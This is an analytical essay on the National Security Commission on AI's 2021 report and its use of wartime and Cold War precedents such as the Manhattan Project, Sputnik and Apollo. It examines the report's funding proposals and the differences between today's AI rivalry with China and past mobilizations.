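# The National Security Commission on AI and the Appeal to Wartime and Cold War Mobilization

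## What did the commission ask for, and which history did it invoke?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary advisory body of 15 members. Congress created it in 2018 to work out what artificial intelligence (AI) meant for American security, and it dissolved in October 2021, seven months after delivering its final report. In that report, the commission called for mobilization, a government-led effort to redirect the country's money, people, firms and universities to a national purpose. Americans who argue for such an effort tend to cite the same few precedents: the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War; the spending on science and schools that followed Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957; and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the moon in 1969. The commission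 cited them too, though in fewer places than one might expect given how much it asked for, and it opened its executive summary by warning that no comparison with the past fits AI comfortably.

### The commission and its argument

Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 directed the commission to examine competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, military risk and ethics, among other matters, according to NSCAI's *Preface*. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other commissioners included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who was about to take over Amazon; Eric Horvitz, chief scientist at Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, who led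 AI at Google Cloud. Others came from universities, research institutes and government, including José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University, and Steve Chien, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

The commissioners voted to approve the 756-page report on March 1, 2021, with Moore and Horvitz abstaining on two chapters over perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. By NSCAI's account, Congress had already put several of the commission's earlier recommendations into the defense act for fiscal 2021. With the final report, the commission supplied ready-to-use drafts of bills and executive orders.

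In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduces the report, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Their argument for this claim has four steps.

The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* starts from the claim that a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person confers an advantage in any field, civilian or military. It concludes that power will go to the countries and companies that harness such machines.

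The commission thought China could pass the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. But in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the online summary of its report's ninth chapter, the commission conceded that the leading indexes still placed the United States ahead, though it argued that the gap was closing quickly.

The third step is that the market will not deal with this unaided. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) states this most fully. It says that most AI progress should stay with private firms and universities, but that even large technology companies could not be expected to match China's resources or make all the investments the United States needed. This was the weakest step in the argument. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*,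 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, its detailed plan for research funding, makes a narrower and stronger point, that some work security depends on, such as methods for testing AI systems, may not attract much private money however rich the industry becomes. The plan also warned that industry was drawing professors and graduate students out of the universities.

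The commission also asked for a new technology council in the White House, as it had in its interim report of October 2020. AI policy cuts across defense, economics and science, and each of the existing presidential councils covered only part of it.

The commission proposed what it called a "government-led process" to restore the balance between government, industry and academia. In practice that meant grants, scholarships, purchasing and coordination. The main proposals rely on payment and persuasion for mobilization, and contain no power to direct a company's production or draft its engineers. The commission ruled out a state-directed economy, a five-year plan and military-civil fusion, which is China's policy of making civilian technology and firms serve military needs.

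### The recommendations and their price

The commission listed the costs of its proposals in the *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to its final report, and described all the figures as initial estimates. In the table below, R&D stands for research and development.

| Recommendation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Technology Competitiveness Council | $2 million a year |
| Second National Defense Education Act (NDEA II) | $8.2 billion, once |
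| US Digital Service Academy | $40 million to start |
| Civilian digital reserve corps | $16 million a year |
| National Technology Foundation | $1 billion in fiscal 2022, rising to $20 billion in fiscal 2026 |
| Non-defense AI R&D | $2 billion in fiscal 2022, doubling each year to $32 billion in fiscal 2026 |
| Defense AI R&D | $8 billion a year |
| Chips (six items) | $34 billion in total |

The council was the cheapest item and the center of the design. The Vice President would chair it, and a new assistant to the President would run it day to day. It would write a national technology strategy and settle conflicts between security, economic and scientific aims. It would operate alongside the existing councils.

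Several proposals addressed the shortage of skilled people, which Schmidt and Work called the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. NDEA II would pay for schooling, retraining and thousands of fellowships in digital subjects. The academy would train current and future government employees, and the reserve would bring in people from industry and universities as civilians. The commission also wanted to make visas and green cards easier for highly skilled immigrants to get, since it did not believe American schools could produce enough specialists in time.

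The National Technology Foundation would be an independent agency beside the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine. It would help move laboratory results toward the market in eight fields, including AI. NSCAI listed the new foundation among the agencies that would spend the non-defense AI money, but the foundation's budget is larger than the entire non-defense AI budget in fiscal 2023 ($5 billion against $4 billion) and fiscal 2024 ($10 billion against $8 billion). Because the foundation would also fund other fields, the two budgets overlap without either containing the other, and adding them together would count some money twice.

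NSCAI called for investment to double annually from a baseline of $1 billion in fiscal 2020. Doubling every year would give $64 billion in fiscal 2026, but the commission's figure is $32 billion because it allowed two years for the first doubling.

In their letter, Schmidt and Work gave yet another figure, asking for $40 billion "to expand and democratize federal AI R&D" without breaking it down. They most likely added the $32 billion for civilian research to the $8 billion for defense. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported those two targets side by side, with the defense figure due by 2025. If so, the $40 billion is a yearly rate that spending would reach by fiscal 2026, and the whole program would cost far more. The civilian research alone adds up to $62 billion over five years.

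The letter's figure for chips, "perhaps $35 billion," is close to the table's $34 billion. The letter presents the money as what it would take to revive chip fabrication in the United States, but only $15 billion of the table's total is for grants for manufacturing plants. Another $5 billion would go to a manufacturing program for packaging, the stage at which finished chips are assembled into usable components. The remaining $14 billion is for research programs and a national semiconductor center.

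The commission set a 2025 deadline for the Department of Defense to build a common digital infrastructure and a workforce at ease with software, speed up purchasing, develop new concepts for fighting with AI, and give up older systems that did not suit that kind of war. No single line in the funding table covers this goal.

MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*, a trade-press article on the draft, noted that at $32 billion a year, AI funding would nearly match federal spending on biomedical research. That is a very large sum for one field of computing, but the United States was already spending about that much on another civilian science in peacetime.

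### Where the history appears

The most open appeal to past mobilization is in chapter 9 of the January draft. After rejecting central planning, NSCAI wrote that Washington had long met challenges by "mobilizing industry and academia" and spending heavily, and that the rivalry with China had brought the country to such a moment. A footnote gave two examples, the Manhattan Project at about $27 billion and Apollo at roughly $121 billion, both in 2020 dollars. The passage does not explain how either program worked or why it succeeded. The appeal rests on the prices, which make $62 billion over five years for civilian AI research look like something the country has managed before. The figures are adjusted only for inflation, and because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s and 1960s, the older programs were a heavier burden on it than these figures suggest. The online summary of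 the chapter that accompanied the final report omits both the sentence about mobilizing and the two prices.

The commission's executive summary, chairs' letter and research-funding plan do not present any wartime program as a model. They do not mention the First World War, and the Second serves as a date in NSCAI's statement that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since then. Schmidt and Work closed their letter by adapting Winston Churchill's November 1942 line about the end of the beginning, and the executive summary refers to a "gathering storm" of foreign interference, which is also the title of the first volume of Churchill's war memoirs. These allusions add gravity, but no recommendation depends on them. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), given to the House on March 12, repeats most of the executive summary and also does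 not present a wartime program as an example to follow.

NSCAI even made a contrary remark in the draft, writing that innovation in national security would need strong leadership "in the absence of an impetus like a major war or terrorist attack". The commission was describing war as a motive it lacked.

The commission relied more on the Cold War, and above all on Sputnik, which it invoked twice. In the draft, it described how alarm over the satellite led Congress to pass the National Defense Education Act (NDEA) in 1958, with over $1 billion for student loans, fellowships and schools, and it credited the act with helping to win the space race and eventually the Cold War. As evidence, it cited the rise in college enrollment from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970. The baby boomers reached college age in the same decade, so the figures cannot show how much the act contributed. The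 commission also invoked Sputnik when it argued for the National Technology Foundation. It recalled that Congress had responded to the satellite with large investments in the NSF, whose grants later contributed to the internet and the smartphone, and argued that the present rivalry called for something bolder still.

Other references come from the ordinary history of American government. Schmidt and Work compared their technology council to the National Security Council, which was created to handle the problems that followed the Second World War. They answered critics of industrial policy and deficits with the example of Dwight Eisenhower, a fiscally conservative Republican who in 1956 joined a Democratic Congress in committing $10 billion, or $96 billion in today's money, to the interstate highways. To argue against waiting, they borrowed Henry Kissinger's idea that leaders have the most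 freedom to act when they know least. The commission wanted a Digital Corps, modeled on the Army Medical Corps, for technologists already in government. One unit of the new foundation would copy the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon office whose program managers fund risky research. NSCAI also compared federal R&D spending, which was 0.7% of gross domestic product in 2018, with a peak that it put at above 2% in the 1970s.

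The commission's recommendations rest on its claims about AI and China, so they would stand unchanged without any mention of the Second World War. But without Sputnik, NDEA II would lose its name and much of its justification, and the case for the National Technology Foundation would lose its opening.

### Proof and template

Yet the executive summary of NSCAI begins, "No comfortable historical reference captures the impact of artificial intelligence." It says AI is not a single breakthrough like the stealth bomber, the race for it does not resemble the race to the moon, and even electricity is a poor comparison. The commission still quoted Thomas Edison on electricity, for his humility about what remained to be discovered. The draft rejects the moon race comparison because Soviet and American scientists worked in "parallel lanes" with hardly any commercial contact, whereas American and Chinese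 laboratories share researchers, projects and supply chains. NSCAI thought it would be counterproductive to cut the ties that benefit American science and business.

The commission can hold both views because a precedent can be used in two ways. It can prove that the American state is able to act on a large scale, provided the government has not since lost that ability. It can also serve as a template for how the next effort should work, but then the old problem has to resemble the new one. People easily slip from the first use to the second. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), a study of the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, observes that scholars and policymakers have appealed to the wartime effort as a template for other problems, often citing the Manhattan Project. The commission mostly kept to the first use, which is safer. Its footnote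 on the bomb and Apollo and its passage on Eisenhower's highways show that Washington has spent sums like these before, without implying anything about what AI is like.

The commission used the National Security Council, the 1958 National Defense Education Act, DARPA, and the Army Medical Corps as templates for institutions and programs it proposed. Copying the form of an office or a scholarship program can make sense even if AI does not resemble a rocket, but only if AI is the sort of problem that such bodies can handle. That has to be argued separately for each of them.

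Even as proof, the history establishes less than the commission needed. It shows that the United States could pay for a bomb, a moon landing and a road network, each of which had a recognizable point of completion. It doesn't show that spending on that scale can secure a lasting lead in a technology with no such point. The precedents are also all successes, and a fair estimate of what national efforts achieve would have to count the failures too. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which Schmidt founded after the commission closed, was less reserved about the comparison. Its main text names the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed (the federal program for COVID-19 vaccines) as examples of American ambition.

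## How did the earlier mobilizations work, and do the recommendations resemble them?

Americans use the word mobilization for at least three things. In the world wars, the government took control of what factories made. In the Manhattan Project and Apollo, it paid for one product and wound the program down after the program succeeded. After 1945, and again after Sputnik, it set up agencies, councils and scholarship programs, several of which still exist. The commission's recommendations mostly resemble this third kind, even though the costs it quoted in its January draft were for the bomb and the moon landing.

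### Control of production

In 1917 the Wilson administration set up the War Industries Board to decide which orders factories should fill first, standardize products and negotiate prices. The board had little legal power of its own and mostly got its way by bargaining, backed by the threat of cutting off a firm's fuel or rail cars. It closed within two months of the armistice.

Franklin Roosevelt gave the War Production Board far more authority when he created it in January 1942. The board could forbid civilian production, and in February car makers stopped building cars for private buyers. It could also decide who received scarce materials. At first it relied on priority ratings for military orders, but the armed services issued so many top ratings that one no longer guaranteed delivery.

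From 1943 the board therefore rationed steel, copper and aluminum directly, under the Controlled Materials Plan. Each large user, such as the Army or the Navy, submitted its needs for the coming quarter. The board divided the expected supply among these users, and each passed its share to contractors, who passed part of theirs to suppliers. A firm without an allotment could seldom get the metal. The government also owned much of the new capacity, because the federal Defense Plant Corporation paid for factories and leased them to companies. At the height of the war, defense spending was more than a third of gross domestic product (GDP).

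The commission proposed nothing of this sort. The closest it came was $15 billion in grants for chip manufacturing, budgeted for about five projects averaging $3 billion each. Private firms would own the plants and decide what to make in them. The commission did favor some compulsion, in the form of tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment and closer screening of foreign investment. Those measures limit what companies may sell abroad and who may invest in them, whereas the War Production Board limited what they could make at home.

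The difference between rationing and grants matters most when something is scarce. Rationing moves the existing supply to the government's preferred users almost at once, leaving less for everyone else. Grants don't take supply from other buyers, but they increase it slowly because a new chip plant takes years to build.

### Programs with a single goal

The commission took its cost figures for the Manhattan Project and Apollo from Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report. The report compared the two programs with federal energy research since the 1970s on funding, perceived threat, clarity of the goal, and who would use the result.

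The Army Corps of Engineers ran the Manhattan Project. Nobody knew which method of making the explosive material would work, so the Corps built both uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington. A laboratory at Los Alamos designed the bombs, and a plutonium bomb worked in a test in July 1945. An early estimate put the cost at about $148 million through 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, almost 15 times as much. It survived the overrun partly because congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding in February 1944, though they knew almost nothing about the work.

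Apollo was public from the start. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. The program cost $19.4 billion, not adjusted for inflation, and a third of that went to the Saturn V rocket.

Each program had one sponsor, one product and a test of success that anyone could recognize. The government was also the only customer, so the products did not need a commercial market. Stine found that energy research differed on these points. It had to diversify supply, be commercially viable and protect the environment, and those aims sometimes conflicted. Private buyers would decide whether the results were useful. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to back large projects that industry considered too uncertain. It closed in 1986, after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration declined to support it.

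AI looks more like energy than the atomic bomb in its goals and customers. The commission wanted AI to strengthen defense, the economy, science and democratic government, and expected private firms to do most of the work. So it wanted research money to go through many agencies rather than a single sponsor, with some tied to public missions and some left to scientists' own ideas.

A few of the commission's goals did have a date or a measure. It wanted the armed forces ready for AI by 2025, but left the Pentagon to set the performance goals that would define readiness. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. An outsider could check whether the country was meeting the chip goal, but the country could never complete it, because the required level rises whenever Chinese manufacturers improve.

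Another advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, did ask for a single-goal program. In 2024 it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work (The Washington Times, 2024).

### Institutions that outlasted the emergency

Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development in 1941 and put Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, in charge. His office signed more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies rather than building government laboratories or putting scientists in uniform. The contracts paid for the research and a share of each laboratory's overheads, and the researchers ran the daily work themselves. Contractors worked on radar, penicillin and the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell as it nears its target. The office also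 managed research on the atomic bomb until the Army took over.

The office closed after the war, as Bush wanted, but federal agencies continued its practice of paying universities for research. Roosevelt had also asked Bush how to organize American science in peacetime. The White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026), a report to the President, recounts that Bush's answer led to the National Science Foundation, which Congress created in 1950.

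The National Security Act of 1947 created the National Security Council to advise the President on coordinating domestic, foreign and military policy. It also created the Central Intelligence Agency and placed the armed services under a secretary of defense.

In response to Sputnik, the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), and Congress created NASA and passed the NDEA, all within a year. Congress also raised the NSF's budget from about $40 million in fiscal 1958 to more than $130 million in fiscal 1959.

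Sputnik gets too much credit, however, for the wider growth in research spending. Federal money for R&D rose from 0.71% of GDP in 1953 to 1.31% in 1957, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), from NCSES, the NSF's statistics office. It rose by less over the next seven years, reaching 1.86% in 1964. The education act also began before Sputnik. According to *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*, officials were already working on the country's shortage of scientific training before the satellite went up. Sputnik then gave them the votes to pass the act. If that is right, the commission was wise to attach draft bills to its report, because proposals that are ready before a crisis are more likely to pass during one.

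Annual federal R&D funding rose by $36 billion between 1957 and 1964, in 2017 dollars, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Companies received half of the increase, much of it for missiles, aircraft and spacecraft. Universities received about an eighth, which nearly quadrupled their federal R&D funding.

These institutions are the commission's best historical evidence because, unlike the bomb and moon landing programs, they supported work on AI itself. In its draft, NSCAI recalled that Air Force money supported the Logic Theorist, a pioneering 1956 AI program, and that ARPA paid for Shakey, a robot that could find its own way around. The NSF supported Andrew Barto's work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, while the field was out of fashion. The commission also cited a study that traced 82% of the algorithms now in use to federally funded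 universities and nonprofits. The individual cases are successes picked in hindsight, and the draft gives no count of the grants that led nowhere.

### Four proposals and their models

Schmidt and Work likened the proposed technology council to the National Security Council, which the President chairs. The new council would include much the same cabinet secretaries and White House officials, but the Vice President would chair it.

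A closer model is the National Aeronautics and Space Council, which Congress created in 1958 and put under the Vice President in 1961. Lyndon Johnson used the position to argue for a moon landing, and Richard Nixon abolished the council in 1973. Even the National Security Council had little influence at first, since Harry Truman skipped most of its meetings until the Korean War. A coordinating council's influence depends on the President's interest in it, and Congress cannot create that interest by passing a law or providing $2 million a year.

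NDEA II follows its model more closely. In the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, Congress tied the nation's security to the skills of its young people and spoke of a "present emergency". The act lent money to students and forgave up to half of the debt of those who became schoolteachers. It also paid for 5,500 graduate fellowships over four years and helped schools buy laboratory equipment. Its $1 billion equals $7 billion to $9 billion in 2020 prices, depending on the price index, and the commission asked for a similar amount, $8.2 billion. Relative to the economy, though, NDEA II would have been much smaller. It would have cost less than 0.04% of GDP in 2021, while the original cost about 0.2% of a year's GDP, spread over several years.

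The emphasis had also shifted, with one commissioner presenting NDEA II in The Hill as a way to address inequities in American education. The commission asked for a single appropriation for the new act, whereas Congress renewed the original several times, and its student loans continued under other names until 2017. *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* (Flattau, Bracken and colleagues, 2005), a study for the White House science office, describes the original act as an important step in opening up careers in science, mathematics and languages. The commission made the stronger claim that the act helped win the Cold War.

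If NSF grants helped to produce the internet and the smartphone, as the commission argued, that is as good a reason to give the NSF more money as to create a National Technology Foundation. After Sputnik, Congress gave more money to the NSF, which already had staff, reviewers and seven years of experience. The commission instead wanted a new agency that would be spending $20 billion a year by its fifth year, more than twice the NSF's 2021 budget. It acknowledged that creating an institution would be hard, and asked Congress not to take the money from the NSF.

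The commission used the record of the National Science Foundation (NSF) to argue for a new foundation, which would copy the NSF's competitive grants and presidentially appointed board but not its focus on basic science. The proposal is closer to the agency that Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia, wanted in the 1940s, which would also have supported applied work and answered to national needs. Vannevar Bush opposed Kilgore and largely won.

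The Digital Service Academy has no precedent in the earlier mobilizations, since West Point was founded in 1802, long before them. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* models the academy on the five military academies, but the new one would train civilians for every federal department and accept private as well as public money. West Point graduates join an army with ranks, a promotion system and a job waiting, whereas the digital academy's graduates would join agencies where, by the commission's account, the main obstacle to recruitment is the difficulty of doing meaningful work with modern tools. The commission proposed Digital Corps and new civilian career fields to address this. Without them, the academy would train people for jobs they might soon leave.

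It would also have produced graduates too late for the commission's military readiness deadline, since students who entered in 2022 would have finished a four-year degree in 2026. The civilian reserve, whose members would work at least 38 days a year, could have put experts into government sooner.

### The cost, then and now

Five years of the civilian AI research the commission wanted would cost more than twice as much as the atomic bomb and about half as much as the moon landings, according to the inflation-adjusted figures in its draft. The programs rank differently when their costs are measured relative to the size of the economy. The figures for the three older programs in the table below come from Stine.

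| Program | Share of GDP in peak year | Share of federal spending in peak year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Apollo | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Energy technology research | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Non-defense AI R&D, as proposed for fiscal 2026 | 0.1% | just under 0.5% |

The last row compares $32 billion with federal spending of roughly $7 trillion and an economy of about $30 trillion. The figure for the economy comes from *American economy is a resilient beast even as job creation slows*, a commentary by the consulting firm RSM on data for late 2025. To match the bomb or Apollo at their peaks as a share of GDP, the government would have to spend about $120 billion a year. Adding the commission's defense research, the new foundation's whole budget and a fifth of the chip money brings the total to $67 billion, or 0.2% of GDP, but this total counts some of the money twice.

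The commission invoked Apollo but asked for funding on the scale of the energy program, which Stine notes is generally viewed as the least successful of the three. The sum wasn't necessarily too small, because a share of GDP measures how much a country gives up, and good AI research may cost less than rockets. The speed of the increase is more worrying. Civilian AI funding would have grown sixteenfold in four years, and funding for all three older programs rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. A fall does little harm once a bomb has been built, but it can leave a research field unable to support the thousands of students it has just taken on.

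The commission also wanted federal funding for R&D of every kind to reach at least 1% of GDP. For comparison, it cited a peak above 2% in the 1970s, a figure from a Council on Foreign Relations report that is wrong in both date and size. According to NCSES, the share peaked at 1.86% in 1964 and fell from 1.40% to 1.04% over the 1970s. The Congressional Budget Office also dates the peak to 1964, when the space program was accelerating. The commission had given the correct figure in its January draft. The error most likely came from confusing federal funding with total American R&D funding, public and private, which stayed above 2% of GDP throughout the 1970s.

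A floor of 1% of GDP would be just over half of the true peak and would return the country to about where it stood in 1990. Federal R&D funding was 0.62% of GDP in 2023, when GDP was $27.7 trillion according to NCSES's *U.S. gross domestic product, R&D*, so reaching the floor that year would have taken about $105 billion more. The commission gave this proposal only a few lines, although the increase is over three times its target for civilian AI research.

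The chairs' comparison also understates the funding for the interstate highways. Schmidt and Work gave $10 billion, but the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 authorized almost $25 billion for the interstates over 13 years, or about $240 billion in today's money at their rate of conversion. The yearly amount reached $2.2 billion in fiscal 1960, and the act kept it at that level for eight years. In fiscal 1960 it was 0.4% of GDP, the same share as the atomic bomb project and Apollo at their peaks.

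The correct figure makes the highways a better precedent for large-scale spending. But the chairs also cited Eisenhower to answer fears of deficits, and the way the highways were funded weakens that answer. In 1955 Congress rejected a plan to borrow the money for the roads. A year later it raised fuel taxes and put the revenue into a trust fund to pay for construction. The chairs' letter proposes no new source of revenue.

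The highways are a limited guide to AI. Engineers already knew how to build them, and a finished road stays useful for decades. The highway precedent gives some support for spending on chip plants and shared computing centers, although computing hardware goes out of date in a few years. It gives much weaker support for spending on research, because nobody can specify the results in advance.

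## How does the AI competition differ from the world wars and the Cold War?

The United States carried out its earlier mobilizations under conditions that no longer hold. It was fighting in both world wars, and during the Cold War it traded little with its main rival. The federal government also dominated research in a way it does not today. Some parts of the commission's case for AI hold up better than others without those conditions.

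### No war and no finish line

A war gives a government a reason to spend that most voters accept, and the spending can stop when the war ends. The commission admitted in its January draft that it had no war or terrorist attack to spur action. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* omits that remark but still calls for White House leadership, cabinet action and bipartisan support in Congress.

The commission was issuing a warning rather than responding to a shock. NSCAI wrote in the draft that AI was not a strategic surprise, so the commission could describe the dangers beforehand instead of explaining later why nobody had listened. It also noted that a computer's victory at the board game Go had shocked other countries into action, but not Americans. Like Eisenhower's officials before the education act of 1958, the commission had its bills ready, but there had been no event like Sputnik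 to win votes for them.

The commission also did not define victory. Schmidt and Work wrote that the country "must win" the AI competition with China, and the commission argued that advances in AI build on themselves and favor whoever moves first. If that is right, a country could in a sense win by reaching the point where its lead sustains itself. In the draft, the commission explained how this happens on digital platforms. More users generate more data, the data improves the algorithms, and better results attract more users, until a few companies dominate. This is plausible for search engines and social networks but less so for military software, since the Chinese army can improve its own systems without attracting American users.

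Schmidt's later organization, SCSP, instead described defeat. In the future it imagined, China controls the world's digital infrastructure and leading platforms, gets most of the jobs and growth from new technologies, and dominates solar, wind and nuclear power. This scenario makes the stakes vivid, but Congress can't use it to judge how much of the loss a given sum for AI research would prevent.

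Some people do name an end point for the competition. Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover on artificial general intelligence, and he brought up the space race and Apollo. Unlike a moon landing, however, general intelligence has no definition that specialists agree on.

The AI competition has no defined endpoint, which is a serious flaw in any comparison with the atomic bomb or Apollo. This matters much less for the Cold War comparison, because the Cold War lasted four decades and had no visible end when Congress passed the National Defense Education Act. Funding is a harder problem. An open-ended contest needs steady budgets, but the commission's plan to double civilian AI research funding every year is better suited to a short effort.

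### Companies that can refuse

In 1942 the War Production Board could tell car makers to stop making cars. Today private companies build the leading AI systems and decide whom to sell them to, and they can turn the government down. The commission counted their independence as a strength, writing in the draft that American technology firms compete for market share and are "not instruments of state power."

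In 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI to pick out militants in drone footage. Thousands of its employees had petitioned the company to stop the work, as The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* recounts. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, so Google's refusal was more embarrassing than damaging. The commission responded to such episodes by saying that the government "must become a better customer and a better partner." Kuiken likewise expected his project to rely on contracts with AI companies.

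The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was a much harder test of this approach. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

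Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from the court record. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary (by then called the secretary of war), ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 he determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days.

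The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in a case concerning a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk of the kind the law covers.

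The government offered payment, tried persuasion and then turned to something closer to compulsion, though of an unusual kind. The War Production Board used its powers to get more of what the armed forces needed, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 still lets the President require companies to fill defense orders ahead of civilian ones. Excluding Claude, by contrast, left the Pentagon with one fewer advanced model. This kind of pressure works through lost business, including business from defense contractors, who are barred from using Claude on Pentagon projects. It is therefore weaker against companies with large civilian markets than against those that depend on military sales.

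The department has a reasonable argument that elected governments, rather than suppliers, should decide which lawful uses the military makes of its tools. But winning that argument in court does not make a supplier a willing partner. The closest precedent for what the commission wanted is Vannevar Bush's wartime research office, which worked through contracts with universities and companies that were glad to help because there was a war on. In peacetime, partnership is likely to work well for chips, medicine and office software, but it is least dependable for weapons and surveillance, where those who appeal to wartime would need it most.

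### A rival that is also a partner

Work said in 2019 that the Soviet Union had been, broadly, a technological inferior. China is a stronger competitor. The economist Robert Atkinson, who heads a technology think tank in Washington, set out the contrast the same month the commission reported. As Atkinson (2021), in *Time for a New National Innovation System for Security and Prosperity*, pointed out, the Soviet population in 1990 was 15% larger than the American one, while China's is more than four times as large. Measured at local prices, China's economy had already overtaken America's by 9%. (He also put Chinese income per head at 17% of the American level, but his other figures imply about 26%.)

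Atkinson added that China has a capitalist economy in which the state is involved in almost every important sector. He conceded that China wastes vast sums, but said its leaders want to dominate advanced industries and will accept the waste. Americans who expect China to stall as the Soviet Union did may therefore be mistaken.

A stronger rival is a good reason for a larger effort, but the United States and China are so closely connected that the usual Cold War methods would hurt both. In the draft, the commission warned that a broad technological break could deprive American universities and companies of scarce researchers, cut efficient supply chains and close off markets and capital. For example, it wanted to preserve America's lead in chips but recognized that American chip firms rely on sales in competitors' markets.

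In *Taking the Helm* (2021), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that Work once led, recommended that the United States and its allies restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment but keep selling it chips. CNAS reasoned that the danger lay in China learning to make advanced chips. That reasoning is weaker for AI, because a country can train powerful models on chips it buys.

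American and Chinese research are just as entangled. According to figures in the commission's draft, Chinese researchers made up roughly 29% of the top tier in deep learning, the branch of AI behind most recent progress. Of 2,800 Chinese participants in a leading conference between 2009 and 2018, about three-quarters were working outside China. Shutting such people out would weaken American laboratories and send talent back to China. But the commission also observed that China saves money by using basic research from the West and concentrating its own funds on applications, so any increase in published American research would partly benefit China.

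The United States also depends on China in other industries. A task force convened by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) listed the concentration of critical supply chains in China among the main threats to American leadership in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

The commission recommended "targeted disentanglement", which meant cutting or controlling ties in a few sensitive sectors and leaving the rest alone. It called immigration limits "far too blunt a tool" for stopping the theft of technology, and argued that attracting Chinese scientists would itself slow China down. It also proposed a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing, in which the two governments would look for joint work on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and would raise concerns about particular uses of new technologies. Separately, the commission wanted the United States to affirm that only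 humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. This part of the plan has a Cold War precedent in the arms control talks between Washington and Moscow.

Targeted disentanglement from China is sensible in principle, but the targets are hard to choose because AI is useful in every industry. The Cold War is still a fair argument for building up science and education at home, but it is a poor guide to how far the United States can separate itself from China.

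### A technology that spreads

AI spreads much more easily than the atomic bomb did. The bomb was a single invention, expensive and secret, and even so, the Soviet Union had its own four years after the United States. Schmidt and Work called AI "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly," and the commission expected many military uses to need only modest resources and good but not great expertise. It cited Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions against Armenia in 2020.

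If much of the technology is available to everyone, the advantage goes to whoever uses it well. The commission accepted this more fully than its space-race language suggests. In the draft, it described putting AI to work as "a slog even after the science is settled," and wrote that many of the largest effects would come from existing algorithms, some of them more than a decade old. The commission said the government lagged behind commercial practice in most kinds of AI, even basic business automation. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* similarly argues that armed forces with the right technology would still be at a disadvantage without the right concepts and operations.

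Schmidt and Work made a good argument against this in the same letter. They wrote that the most advanced research needs so much computing power and data that only a few large companies and powerful states may be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. Both claims can be true, because the newest systems may be very expensive while slightly older ones are cheap and widely available. The case for a concentrated national program then depends on how much a country gains from having the newest system while it stays ahead. Such a program makes sense if a short lead in AI could decide a war, or speed up further research so much that rivals never catch up. If rivals can copy most advances before anyone has put them to full use, more of the money should go to training, purchasing and organization.

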